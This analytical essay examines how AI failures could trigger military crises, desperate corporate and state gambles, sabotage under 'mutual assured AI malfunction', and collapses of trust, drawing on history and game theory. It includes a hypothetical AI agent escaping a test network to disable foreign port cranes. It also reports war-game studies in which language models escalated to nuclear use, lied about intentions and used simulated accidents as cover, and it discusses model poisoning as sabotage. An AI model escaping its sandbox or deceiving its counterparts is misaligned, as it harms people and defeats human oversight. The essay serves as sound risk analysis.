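Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already airborne. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped to produce it and that it was wrong about the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts that they called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage. The published accounts don't explain why the officials looked again. It may have been a routine check,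 which would probably catch a similar error next time, or one person's suspicion, which might not.

CNN's story relies entirely on unnamed sources, and the claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The command and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and neither had issued a statement, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since called for inspectors general to investigate. But their letter cites a public report of the incident, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, so it does not independently confirm the story. No official account seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

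Even if every detail of the story is true, a boarding would probably not have led to war. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used faulty maps to locate a different target. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and many people there never believed the bombing was an accident, although the United States apologised and paid compensation.

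Both mistakes happened without AI, but AI could change how often such mistakes occur and how quickly people act on them. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a strategy to give AI models to its three million civilian and military personnel. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common standard for catching them.

Suppose that analysts write 100,000 reports a year with AI, that one in a thousand contains an error bad enough to start an operation, and that reviewers catch 99% of those errors in time. One operation a year would go ahead on false information. If a crisis doubled the number of reports and tired reviewers caught only 95% of the errors, ten operations a year would go ahead. These numbers are invented, but a setback such as the nine-day blackout would create such a crisis, and ministers would demand to know within hours who was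 responsible.

### An act that no government ordered

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to test the company's own defences. The agent gets out of the test network and shuts down the cranes at a port in another country, which is in a dispute with the developer's country over some islands. Investigators correctly trace the attack to a data centre in the developer's country, but the trace doesn't show whether the government there ordered the attack or knew about it.

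The accused government will deny responsibility, but a guilty government would do the same. Suppose the victim sees a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate, and thinks that an innocent government would certainly deny it and a guilty one would do so 95% of the time. After the denial, the chance is still 29%. Suppose the accused government instead lets foreign investigators read the AI agent's logs. An innocent government might do this 80% of the time and a guilty one only 5%, so the chance would fall below 3%.

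A direct line between leaders, like the 1963 hotline or the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, can deliver a denial quickly but can't make it convincing. For that, governments would also have to agree in advance on what evidence to show each other. They would have reason to refuse, because an agent's logs could reveal what a country's best systems can do. In Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Shen Yi, a Fudan University academic who was not speaking for the Chinese government, argued that the two countries could manage such risks without sharing core algorithms or military models.

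In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a version of this problem into simulated nuclear crises between language models. The program occasionally replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one, and only that model was informed that the change was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the simulations. Opponents could not tell them from deliberate moves, and some models used accidents as cover for intentional escalation. Governments could likewise blame rogue AI for attacks they ordered. If they do, victims will have less reason to believe that explanation when it is true.

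### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A state can also choose war without being mistaken about anything. Both sides lose something by fighting, so some peaceful bargain should leave both better off. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight anyway, and one of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

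Suppose countries A and B both want something that yields 10 points this year and 90 in later years. If they fight now, A has a 60% chance of winning all 100 points, and each side loses 10 points whoever wins. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 points from war and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. A deal that gave A 60 points and B 40 would leave both better off than war.

But B is about to finish an AI system that will reduce A's chance of winning a later war to 20%. A war over the remaining 90 points would then be worth only (20% × 90) − 10 = 8 to A, so B could offer A 8 points and keep 82. Even if B gives up all of this year's 10 points, A can count on only 10 + 8 = 18 in total. War now is worth 50, so A attacks. Both countries would have preferred the deal, but even if B offered it sincerely, A would have no way to hold B to it.

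If the system would reduce A's chance only to 58%, a later war would be worth about 42 points to A. Adding this year's 10 points, A could count on 52 points from peace and would have no reason to attack. So B can remove the danger by limiting its system in a way that A can check, but not just by promising to use the system kindly.

An AI accident can tempt a country to attack a rival by revealing or causing a shift in power between them. An accident in country B's laboratory may reveal a system that country A knew nothing about. Or the accident may happen in A, which then slows its own developers while B carries on, shifting power towards B. An accident can also reduce the danger of war by damaging the programme that was pulling ahead or by frightening both countries into limits that they can verify.

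States have acted on similar reasoning before. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it had many bombs, though some Americans wanted to. The leaders of A would also have to be fairly sure that B's system would work and be decisive, which is harder to predict for AI than for a bomb.

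### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state's survival whether it goes well or badly. The rival could lose control of its system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The three therefore expect states to threaten action short of war. States will disable any project that looks threatening, and because each state expects this, it has less reason to start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attacker can expect its own ruin. They expect that a US crash programme to build superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation.

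*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible attacks ranging from cyberattacks and model poisoning (secretly corrupting an AI system so that it works badly) to, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or the supply chain for AI chips. In the example of A and B, a successful threat would keep B from finishing its system, so A's chances would never fall to 20%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that this kind of deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a country in a race tries to slow only its rival. MAIM could therefore be a form of restraint, though it relies on fear of attack.

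Threatening to attack a rival's AI project would work as a deterrent only if each side could see what the other was building and could reliably stop it. Satellites can't photograph a better training method the way they can photograph a missile silo. Governments also haven't agreed how much progress would justify an attack. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, but acting early will mean sabotaging ordinary research.

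*Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance and security could make AI projects very hard to sabotage covertly. If so, physical attack, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a last resort, would be the only option left. Deterrence would then depend on threatening to hit data centres with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

The precedents for sabotaging a rival's programme are not very reassuring. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. States are clearly willing to do this, but none of those targets could retaliate as the United States or China could, and North Korea has nuclear weapons today despite the sabotage.

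The worst difficulty with setbacks is that sabotage looks like an accident. A state that poisons a model wants it to malfunction, and AI systems often malfunction without sabotage. If rivals had announced that they would sabotage each other's AI, ministers would suspect a rival before the investigation into the nine-day blackout began. The developer could also blame sabotage to avoid responsibility.

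A supporter of MAIM could answer that states will sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone approves, so they should agree on some limits. That may be right, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that mutual sabotage could be the default. But mutual sabotage would make a quick and trusted explanation of every large AI accident much more important than it is now.

### Language models in war games

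Since 2024 researchers have been testing how language models behave in international crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a diplomatic war game. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, and in rare cases these ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues simulated a crisis between the United States and China in another early study, and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Developers have since replaced those models several times.

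Payne, of King's College London, had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each turn, both sides chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns in total.

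At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident Payne had built in turned an already severe choice into the worst one. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, and only once. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions. When a model threatened or launched a nuclear strike, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

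Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games with no time limit and in every game with one. This resembles the commitment problem, because a player that expects to lose by a certain turn gains nothing by waiting. But only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

In a much larger study, models recommended using nuclear weapons less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios to eight models, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In roughly half the scenarios, the model had to advise a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. In their answers to those scenarios, models recommended using nuclear weapons under 2% of the time and threatening to use them 8% to 22% of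 the time, depending on the model.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Payne's 95% is a share of games and the 2% is a share of answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of the games would include at least one. The rest of the gap may come from the design of Payne's games, which let hostility build up over many turns, rewarded winning and made one of the leaders willing to take risks.

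The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent varied only the language in a crisis over an invented resource, and some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

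Few studies compare models with people. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options that students at American universities had received in simulated crises over Taiwan, the Arctic and the Middle East, and a wildfire at home. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time.

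These games are weak evidence about how governments would behave. Payne describes his scenarios as "deliberately artificial", and a model, unlike a leader, has no family who could die in a war. Real leaders have gone through several nuclear crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, but such restraint was rare in Payne's games. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

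The games are better evidence of the advice a model might give. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a leader can keep control and still choose from a list of options that a model helped write. If the model readily suggests nuclear threats and answers differently each time, the options on that list may depend partly on chance.

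### Why crises usually stop short of war

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Relations with Washington were very poor, and the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, ground radar had detected nothing, and he didn't fully trust the new satellite system. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

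In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some Soviet commanders seem to have feared that it was cover for a real attack, and they put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, learned of this and advised against raising the alert on his own side. The exercise ended as planned. Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were.

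People can doubt a warning of nuclear attack even when they have strong reason to expect one. But the fact that past false alarms ended safely doesn't prove that the risk was small. If each serious false alarm had a one-in-ten chance of causing nuclear war, the world would still have a 59% chance of getting through five of them. Payne similarly argues that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is because every nuclear crisis so far has ended without their use.

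There are many more cases of cyberattacks between states. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness catalogued incidents between rival states and found that most did limited damage and that victims seldom responded with force. Iran responded to the sabotage of its nuclear programme mainly with cyberattacks of its own. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage worldwide, and the United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges. Israel did respond with force in May 2019, when it bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

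Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether victims of cyberattacks hold back only because the attacks do less damage. In survey experiments published in 2019, they described attacks on the United States to Americans, varying how the attacks were carried out. People were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they judged its damage comparable to that of other attacks. Schneider also studied American war games and found that the players, many of them officials and officers, were similarly reluctant. A survey can't reproduce public anger after a real attack, but the surveys, the war games and the historical record all suggest that victims are reluctant to answer cyberattacks with force.

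This is fairly good evidence that an AI-aided attack on a pipeline or a water company would not by itself start a war. It is weaker evidence about the nine-day blackout, which killed 2,000 people, because no known cyberattack has killed nearly that many. States might also react differently if they were already close to fighting, or if they thought the attack was meant to blind them before a larger one.

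AI could also weaken the kind of doubt that helped Petrov recognize a false alarm in 1983. He was wary of his warning system partly because it was new. An officer whose AI system has been right for five years has less reason to question its next warning. In the Chinese ship incident, the officials who received the report did not at first know that a machine was involved, so they could not consider whether it had made a mistake.

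## Why desperate leaders and companies take larger gambles

A leader can knowingly choose a plan that will probably fail if every safer plan means losing office, the war or the company. An AI setback could put several people in that position at once. After the nine-day blackout, the minister who approved the grid system might expect to lose her job, and the developer might owe more in damages than the company is worth.

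### Facing ruin and facing a loss

Gambling for resurrection means choosing a risky option because the safe one would bring ruin anyway. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analysed it as a problem between a head of government and the public. The leader knows much more about a war than the public, who can't tell whether a decision was sensible at the time. People therefore judge by the result and remove leaders who lose. This discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on when a well-informed public would stop.

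Suppose a country must choose between a safe course that costs it 10 points for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of gaining 50 points and an 80% chance of losing 100. The gamble's expected result is (0.2 × 50) − (0.8 × 100) = −70, so the country should accept the loss of 10. But if the public removes its leader after any loss, the leader can stay in office only by winning the gamble, and a leader who cares only about office will take it. A leader who gives the country's points the same weight as their own will gamble only if office is worth more than 300 points to them, because a 20% chance of keeping it has to make up for 60 points of extra expected loss.

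The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a different reason in 1979, in what they called prospect theory. They found that people take more risks when they face a loss, even if nobody will punish them for it. In one experiment with imaginary money, 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the gains were changed to losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was slightly worse on average.

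According to prospect theory, each further point of loss hurts a little less than the one before, which makes a gamble attractive to someone facing a certain loss. But people also feel losses more strongly than gains (Tversky and Kahneman 1992). With the typical values they estimated, the certain loss of 10 in the example feels like −17 and the gamble like −78, so most people would take the safe course. The same people would gamble if they had a 20% chance of losing nothing and an 80% chance of losing 12.5, an average loss of 10. Prospect theory can therefore explain gambles that are about as good as the safe course or a little worse, while gambling for resurrection can explain much worse ones.

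Wanting to stay in office can also encourage caution, if a leader already expects a good result. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, modelled leaders who care only about staying in office, which requires support from more than half of the people who matter politically. The model scores the result of a conflict from 0 to 1, and in the simplest case that score is the probability that each of these people supports the leader. With 200 of them, the model gives a leader heading for a result of 0.4 an 8% chance of staying in office. An even gamble between 0.2 and 0.6 has the same average result but raises the chance to 46%, so this leader has reason to take it. A leader heading for 0.6 has reason to avoid an even gamble between 0.4 and 0.8, because it would lower the chance of staying in office from 92% to 54%.

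Unlike Downs and Rocke's leader, these leaders know nothing that the public doesn't, so publishing more information would not remove the incentive. In the race model, a team with enmity of 1 has a similar incentive, because it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

### Germany's submarine campaign, 1917

By the end of 1916 Germany was holding its enemies back on land, but they had more people and money, and a British blockade was keeping out food and fuel. German submarines could sink ships supplying Britain, but an unrestricted campaign would mean sinking merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones, and would probably bring the United States into the war. On 9 January 1917 Germany's leaders decided to start the unrestricted campaign on 1 February. The United States entered the war in April, and Germany surrendered the following year.

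Goemans and Fey consider this a gamble for political survival. Germany's rulers were unwilling to share power with the working class and hoped to reward it instead with conquered land and payments from defeated enemies. They feared that a peace without such gains would bring higher taxes and perhaps a revolution. British leaders could reward people for their sacrifices with the vote, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate. A disappointing peace was therefore much more dangerous to the German elite than to the British one.

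Some of the people who made the decision talked like gamblers. General Erich Ludendorff, one of the two commanders who dominated German strategy, said he did not expect submarines to defeat England, but hoped they would make it ready for a "sensible peace". The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long resisted the campaign as an all-or-nothing bet. When he asked where Germany would be if the admirals were wrong, the navy asked him where Germany would be in the autumn if it had not used its submarines.

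*Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) reprints the findings of a 1920 German parliamentary inquiry, which show how the chancellor's resistance ended. The day before the decision, the military leaders agreed to replace him if he refused, and he did not oppose them. The government also abandoned a safer option. It had earlier encouraged President Woodrow Wilson to help arrange peace talks, and on 4 January the chancellor drafted a telegram authorizing his ambassador to tell Wilson Germany's main terms in confidence. Nobody sent it, and three days later the foreign secretary told the ambassador to stall.

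The inquiry's members wrote after a defeat that everyone wanted to blame on somebody else, and one of the seven dissented. Their account still suggests that Goemans and Fey simplify when they treat the German leadership as a single gambler. The chancellor's most immediate danger was losing his job for being cautious.

The historian Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, gives reasons to doubt that desperation explains Germany's decision to launch its submarine campaign. The navy had spent sixteen months building its case with the help of bankers, grain merchants and professors. Supporters of the campaign had many motives, including faith in a new weapon, revenge for the blockade and hope of conquest. The chancellor called the submarines Germany's "last card" but also rated their chances as "downright favorable". If he believed the second claim, he was making a bad forecast more than gambling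 against the odds.

The forecast came from Holtzendorff (1916), the chief of the naval staff, in a secret memorandum published as *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*. He estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month and frighten away 1.2 million tons of neutral ships. After five months, Britain would have lost 4.2 million tons, or 39%, and would have to ask for peace before American troops could arrive in large numbers.

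The submarines sank about 630,000 tons a month for the first four months, slightly more than he had predicted. But Britain ploughed up grassland, rationed food and gathered its merchant ships into protected convoys, and it did not ask for peace. Germany had begun the campaign with 111 submarines, of which only about 32 could be on patrol at any time.

Holtzendorff's memorandum supports both interpretations. He promised success in detail, but he also wrote that a war ending in general exhaustion would be disastrous for Germany and that "no other choice remains to us". People who need a plan to work may look less hard for its flaws, so desperation could have made the bad forecast easier to believe. The surviving documents can't show how much the desperation and the forecast each contributed.

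Historians also question whether Germany was as desperate as its leaders believed. Afflerbach's *On a Knife Edge* argues that the war could have gone either way until relatively late and that many influential Germans wanted a compromise peace. Publishers Weekly's review of the historian David Stevenson's *1917* reports his view that the war "remained Germany's to lose" at the start of that year. The Russian monarchy collapsed within two months of the start of the submarine campaign, so Germany might have had a better chance if it had waited instead of gambling. Leaders who wrongly believe they are finished can still gamble for resurrection. But if many influential Germans would have accepted a compromise, Goemans and Fey may overstate how much the elite feared one.

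An opponent can sometimes prevent such a gamble by offering better terms. British ministers knew that an unrestricted submarine campaign was likely, but still demanded full reparation and the removal of Prussia's military caste from power. In Goemans and Fey's model, the stronger side offers acceptable terms only if the result matters more to its own supporters than to the weaker side's supporters. A country winning an AI race might similarly be able to stop a rival from gambling by offering it a share of the benefits, but might not think that preventing the gamble was worth giving up that share.

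### Japan's decision for war, 1941

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japan's assets, which soon cut off the American oil that made up about four-fifths of Japan's supply. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years. To get the oil back, it would probably have had to withdraw from China, where its army had been fighting since 1937. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, compared the country to a patient who was slowly getting worse and might be saved by a dangerous operation.

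Many Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had promised successes for only six months to a year. The economic historian Kuniaki Makino explains the decision to fight with prospect theory. Peace seemed to mean certain decline, while war offered a small chance of a good result, though it would probably end much worse. In November Mitsumasa Yonai, a former prime minister, argued against war, warning the emperor that Japan might bring on sudden ruin by trying to avoid a gradual decline.

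Goemans and Fey suggest that gambling for political survival may explain the Japanese decision too, but they don't examine the evidence. Japanese leaders had reason to fear for their positions and even their lives, since naval officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932 and army officers had attempted a coup in 1936. But Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe resigned in October 1941 when he could not get the army to compromise, so leaving office was at least possible.

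Other historians put less weight on a deliberate gamble. According to Goemans and Fey, Scott Sagan attributes the war to miscalculation because he thinks the United States provoked Japan unintentionally. Eri Hotta describes leaders who privately doubted the plan but would not take responsibility for stopping it. These explanations can all be partly true, since a group afraid of losing may also misread its opponent and avoid awkward questions. Overall, the evidence from Japan fits prospect theory's fear of a certain loss better than it fits a leader's fear of losing office.

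### The Boeing 737 MAX

A company may cut corners to protect its market even when it is not close to bankruptcy. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of the A320, the main competitor to Boeing's 737. The following summer American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering a completely new design, but it quickly decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead. The resulting model was the 737 MAX. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. In both crashes a single sensor gave false readings, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

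After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that pressure to compete with the A320neo had affected several safety decisions. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the 737 MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. In 2013 employees discussed how describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. The manuals that airlines gave their pilots did not explain MCAS. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software and considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

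The first crash was a warning to Boeing and its regulator. In December 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software, and the second crash came three months later. The agency then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing far more than simulator training would have.

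Boeing made a profit of about $4 billion in 2011, so a slower programme would have hurt it without ruining it. Prospect theory seems to fit better than gambling for resurrection, because managers were trying to keep customers they were used to having. But there is little sign that they thought they were gambling. As with the German navy's forecast, an optimistic assumption made the risk look small, and checking that assumption would have caused delay.

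Investigators who start with two crashes will find pressures that could explain them, but other companies may have built safe aircraft under similar pressure without anyone investigating them. The economist Nancy Rose avoided this problem by studying 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among the smaller ones. This suggests that financial trouble can affect safety well before a company fails, though her study can't show that managers knowingly took more risks.

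### When an AI developer would gamble

Limited liability can put a company in the same position as the leader who will lose office anyway. Suppose the developer of the grid system has assets of $5 billion and owes $8 billion to victims of the blackout. If it stops selling its product and pays what it can, the owners get nothing. If it rushes out a more powerful model with little testing, it has a 20% chance of earning another $10 billion and an 80% chance of causing a further $30 billion of damage. If the gamble succeeds, the owners keep $7 billion after paying the victims, and if it fails, they still get nothing. The gamble is worth $1.4 billion on average to the owners, but society can expect to lose $22 billion once the new damage is counted.

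Evidence from 2025 shows that leading developers were under strong competitive pressure, but not that they were this desperate. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine some new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient. The same month it revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly, and to make it only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In July Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model, then published one in August.

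In December 2025, after Google released its Gemini 3 model, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to prioritize improving ChatGPT over other projects. A company may react this way when it might lose its lead, even while its sales are growing.

OpenAI's finances could make a sudden drop in demand more dangerous. In November 2025, Altman said the company expected to end the year with sales running at more than $20 billion a year. He also said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, largely for computing power. That averages $175 billion a year, nearly nine times those sales. Such commitments are manageable if sales grow quickly or suppliers agree to wait. But if a setback scared away customers and investors, a developer that could not reduce its payments might need a successful new model very soon.

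A company can much more easily afford a safety delay while investors are still willing to fund it. OpenAI paused some of its training after the AI agent attacks of 2026, which suggests that not every threatened developer gambles. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge because it feared falling behind, not because it was close to failing. After a setback, the developers most likely to gamble may be weaker, little-known companies.

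### Why threatened organisations can become cautious

Some research finds that organisations respond to threats by becoming more rigid. In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton reviewed studies of individuals, groups and organisations and found that those under threat often consider less information, concentrate control at the top and rely on familiar routines. An electricity company might switch off an unfamiliar AI system and go back to human operators. For an AI developer, however, the familiar routine may be to train a larger model and release it before competitors release theirs. Rigidity would make that company less adventurous without making it safer, and its senior managers might hear fewer warnings.

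James March and Zur Shapira proposed that managers' risk-taking depends on what they are paying attention to. Managers tend to take more risks when they focus on a target they have missed, and may take fewer when they focus on survival. But the original example shows that a focus on survival can also lead to more risk-taking. A company with reserves of 15 points will certainly survive a guaranteed loss of 10 but has only a 20% chance of surviving the gamble, so if it cares only about survival, it will accept the loss. If the same company has reserves of 5, the guaranteed loss will destroy it, so it will take the gamble, which still offers a 20% chance of survival.

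Studies of companies in financial trouble often find less gambling than this theory might suggest. Gregor Andrade and Steven Kaplan studied 31 heavily indebted companies that had run into difficulty and found no evidence that they had made unusually risky investments. Joshua Rauh found that companies with weak credit ratings and poorly funded pension plans put more of their pension money into safe assets, even though the government insured much of what they owed pensioners. Managers may avoid gambles to protect their reputations, and lenders can restrict what they do.

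American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, gambled in the 1980s. Many were insolvent after interest rates rose, but regulators let them stay open, and the government insured their depositors. Some made risky property loans that would rescue them if the loans paid off but cost the government money if they did not. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress required regulators to restrict a weak bank's activities as its capital fell and, in most cases, to close it before the capital ran out.

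Governments could apply the same idea to AI by requiring developers to hold enough insurance or reserves to survive an accident, and by letting regulators take control of a failing developer's models before its owners have nothing left to lose. A rescue might also encourage caution, but only if the developer had to stop the dangerous work in return, since a company that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful beforehand.

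Political leaders' willingness to gamble depends heavily on whether the public blames them for the original mistake. The political scientist Sarah Croco found that voters are more likely to punish leaders for a bad result in a war if those leaders share responsibility for starting it, which gives such leaders more reason to keep fighting for a better result. A successor who opposed the war can end it and blame someone else. Similarly, a minister who took office after the blackout would find it much easier to admit that the grid system was a mistake than the minister who approved it would.

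## How damage and cover-ups destroy trust

The minister who approved the grid system and the company that built it could also try to hide their mistake. Suppose they blamed a storm for the nine-day blackout, and a newspaper exposed the lie a year later. People would learn that the AI system had failed and that the officials responsible for warning them had lied about it. In the next emergency, many people might ignore a true warning.

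### Three kinds of trust

People who trust governments and regulators are more willing to follow their instructions and support their rules. Suppose officials discover that a popular AI system is letting intruders into hospital networks, and ask everyone to switch it off for a week. *Attachment in the time of COVID-19*, a study of who followed pandemic guidelines, describes two ways trust affects compliance. People are more likely to think an instruction is sensible if they trust the authorities, and to think their own effort is worthwhile if they trust their fellow citizens to follow it too. If enough people distrust either the officials or each other, the AI system will stay in use.

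Trust in AI developers means believing what they report about their own systems. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous defect, and a developer's tests find 95% of such defects with no false alarms. If the developer reports honestly, a clean report lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to about 0.6%. If it hides half of the defects it finds, a clean report lowers the chance only to 5.5%. A regulator who wrongly suspects an honest developer of hiding half must assume the same 5.5% chance after a clean report. The regulator must then delay safe models or approve a larger number of dangerous ones. A developer that nobody trusts also can't warn the public effectively, because people may take its warnings for advertising.

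Trust between rival states matters for agreements that nobody can fully check. Suppose two countries are considering a limit on AI training. Each gains 10 points if both comply, loses 40 if the other secretly cheats, and gains nothing without a deal. A country should sign only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to comply. That threshold falls to 67% if inspectors would catch half of all cheating in time to prevent the loss, and to 29% if they would catch nine-tenths. Inspections can therefore replace much of the trust, but only where inspectors can see what they need to check.

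Losing trust is dangerous when people stop believing true reports and have no better source. But if a developer is hiding defects, a regulator is safer distrusting what the developer says.

### What epidemics did to trust

Nobody surveyed trust in 1918, so Aassve, Alfani and colleagues (2021), in *Epidemics and trust*, estimated it from the attitudes of Americans descended from immigrants. Children partly inherit their parents' attitudes, so if the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 made Italians less trusting, Americans whose ancestors left Italy after it should be less trusting than those whose ancestors left before.

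Aassve and colleagues used Americans' answers to a long-running General Social Survey question about whether most people can be trusted. They compared 10,107 people whose ancestors had probably emigrated by 1918 with 4,901 whose ancestors had probably emigrated later, across 18 countries of origin. For each additional influenza death per thousand inhabitants in the country of origin, the share of descendants who trusted other people fell by 1.4 percentage points. With a death rate one standard deviation higher (4.4 more deaths per thousand), the share fell by 6.6 points; the average share was 44%.

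Those are large effects, but they rest on only two figures for each country. The researchers also had to use the respondent's year of birth to guess when each family had emigrated. The result held up in many checks, such as leaving out Mexico, which had an unusually high death rate. But they could not test whether the pandemic had changed which kinds of people chose to emigrate.

In *The Political Scar of Epidemics*, Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy (2024) studied whether later epidemics affected people's trust in their own governments. They combined Gallup surveys of about 750,000 people in 142 countries from 2006 to 2018 with records of 47 epidemics since 1970. They compared people who had lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25, when political attitudes tend to form, with other people in the same country.

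Compared with people who had experienced no epidemic at that age, those with the highest exposure were 5.1 percentage points less likely to have confidence in the national government, 6.2 points less likely to approve of the country's leader and 7.2 points less likely to think elections were honest. About half of all respondents gave the positive answer to each question. The highest exposure meant that epidemics had affected an average of 3.2% of the population a year for eight years. Few people had exposure close to that, so the typical loss was much smaller. The effect was up to four times as large among people aged 26 to 35 and had nearly disappeared about two decades after the epidemic.

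The loss of trust was more than twice as large among people who had lived through an epidemic under a weak government. Weak governments also responded more slowly to COVID-19, so people may have been reacting to a poor response more than to the disease. In an earlier column, Aksoy, Eichengreen and Saka (2020) warned of a spiral in which a poor response causes distrust, which makes the next response worse. An AI setback could raise the risk of a later catastrophe in the same way.

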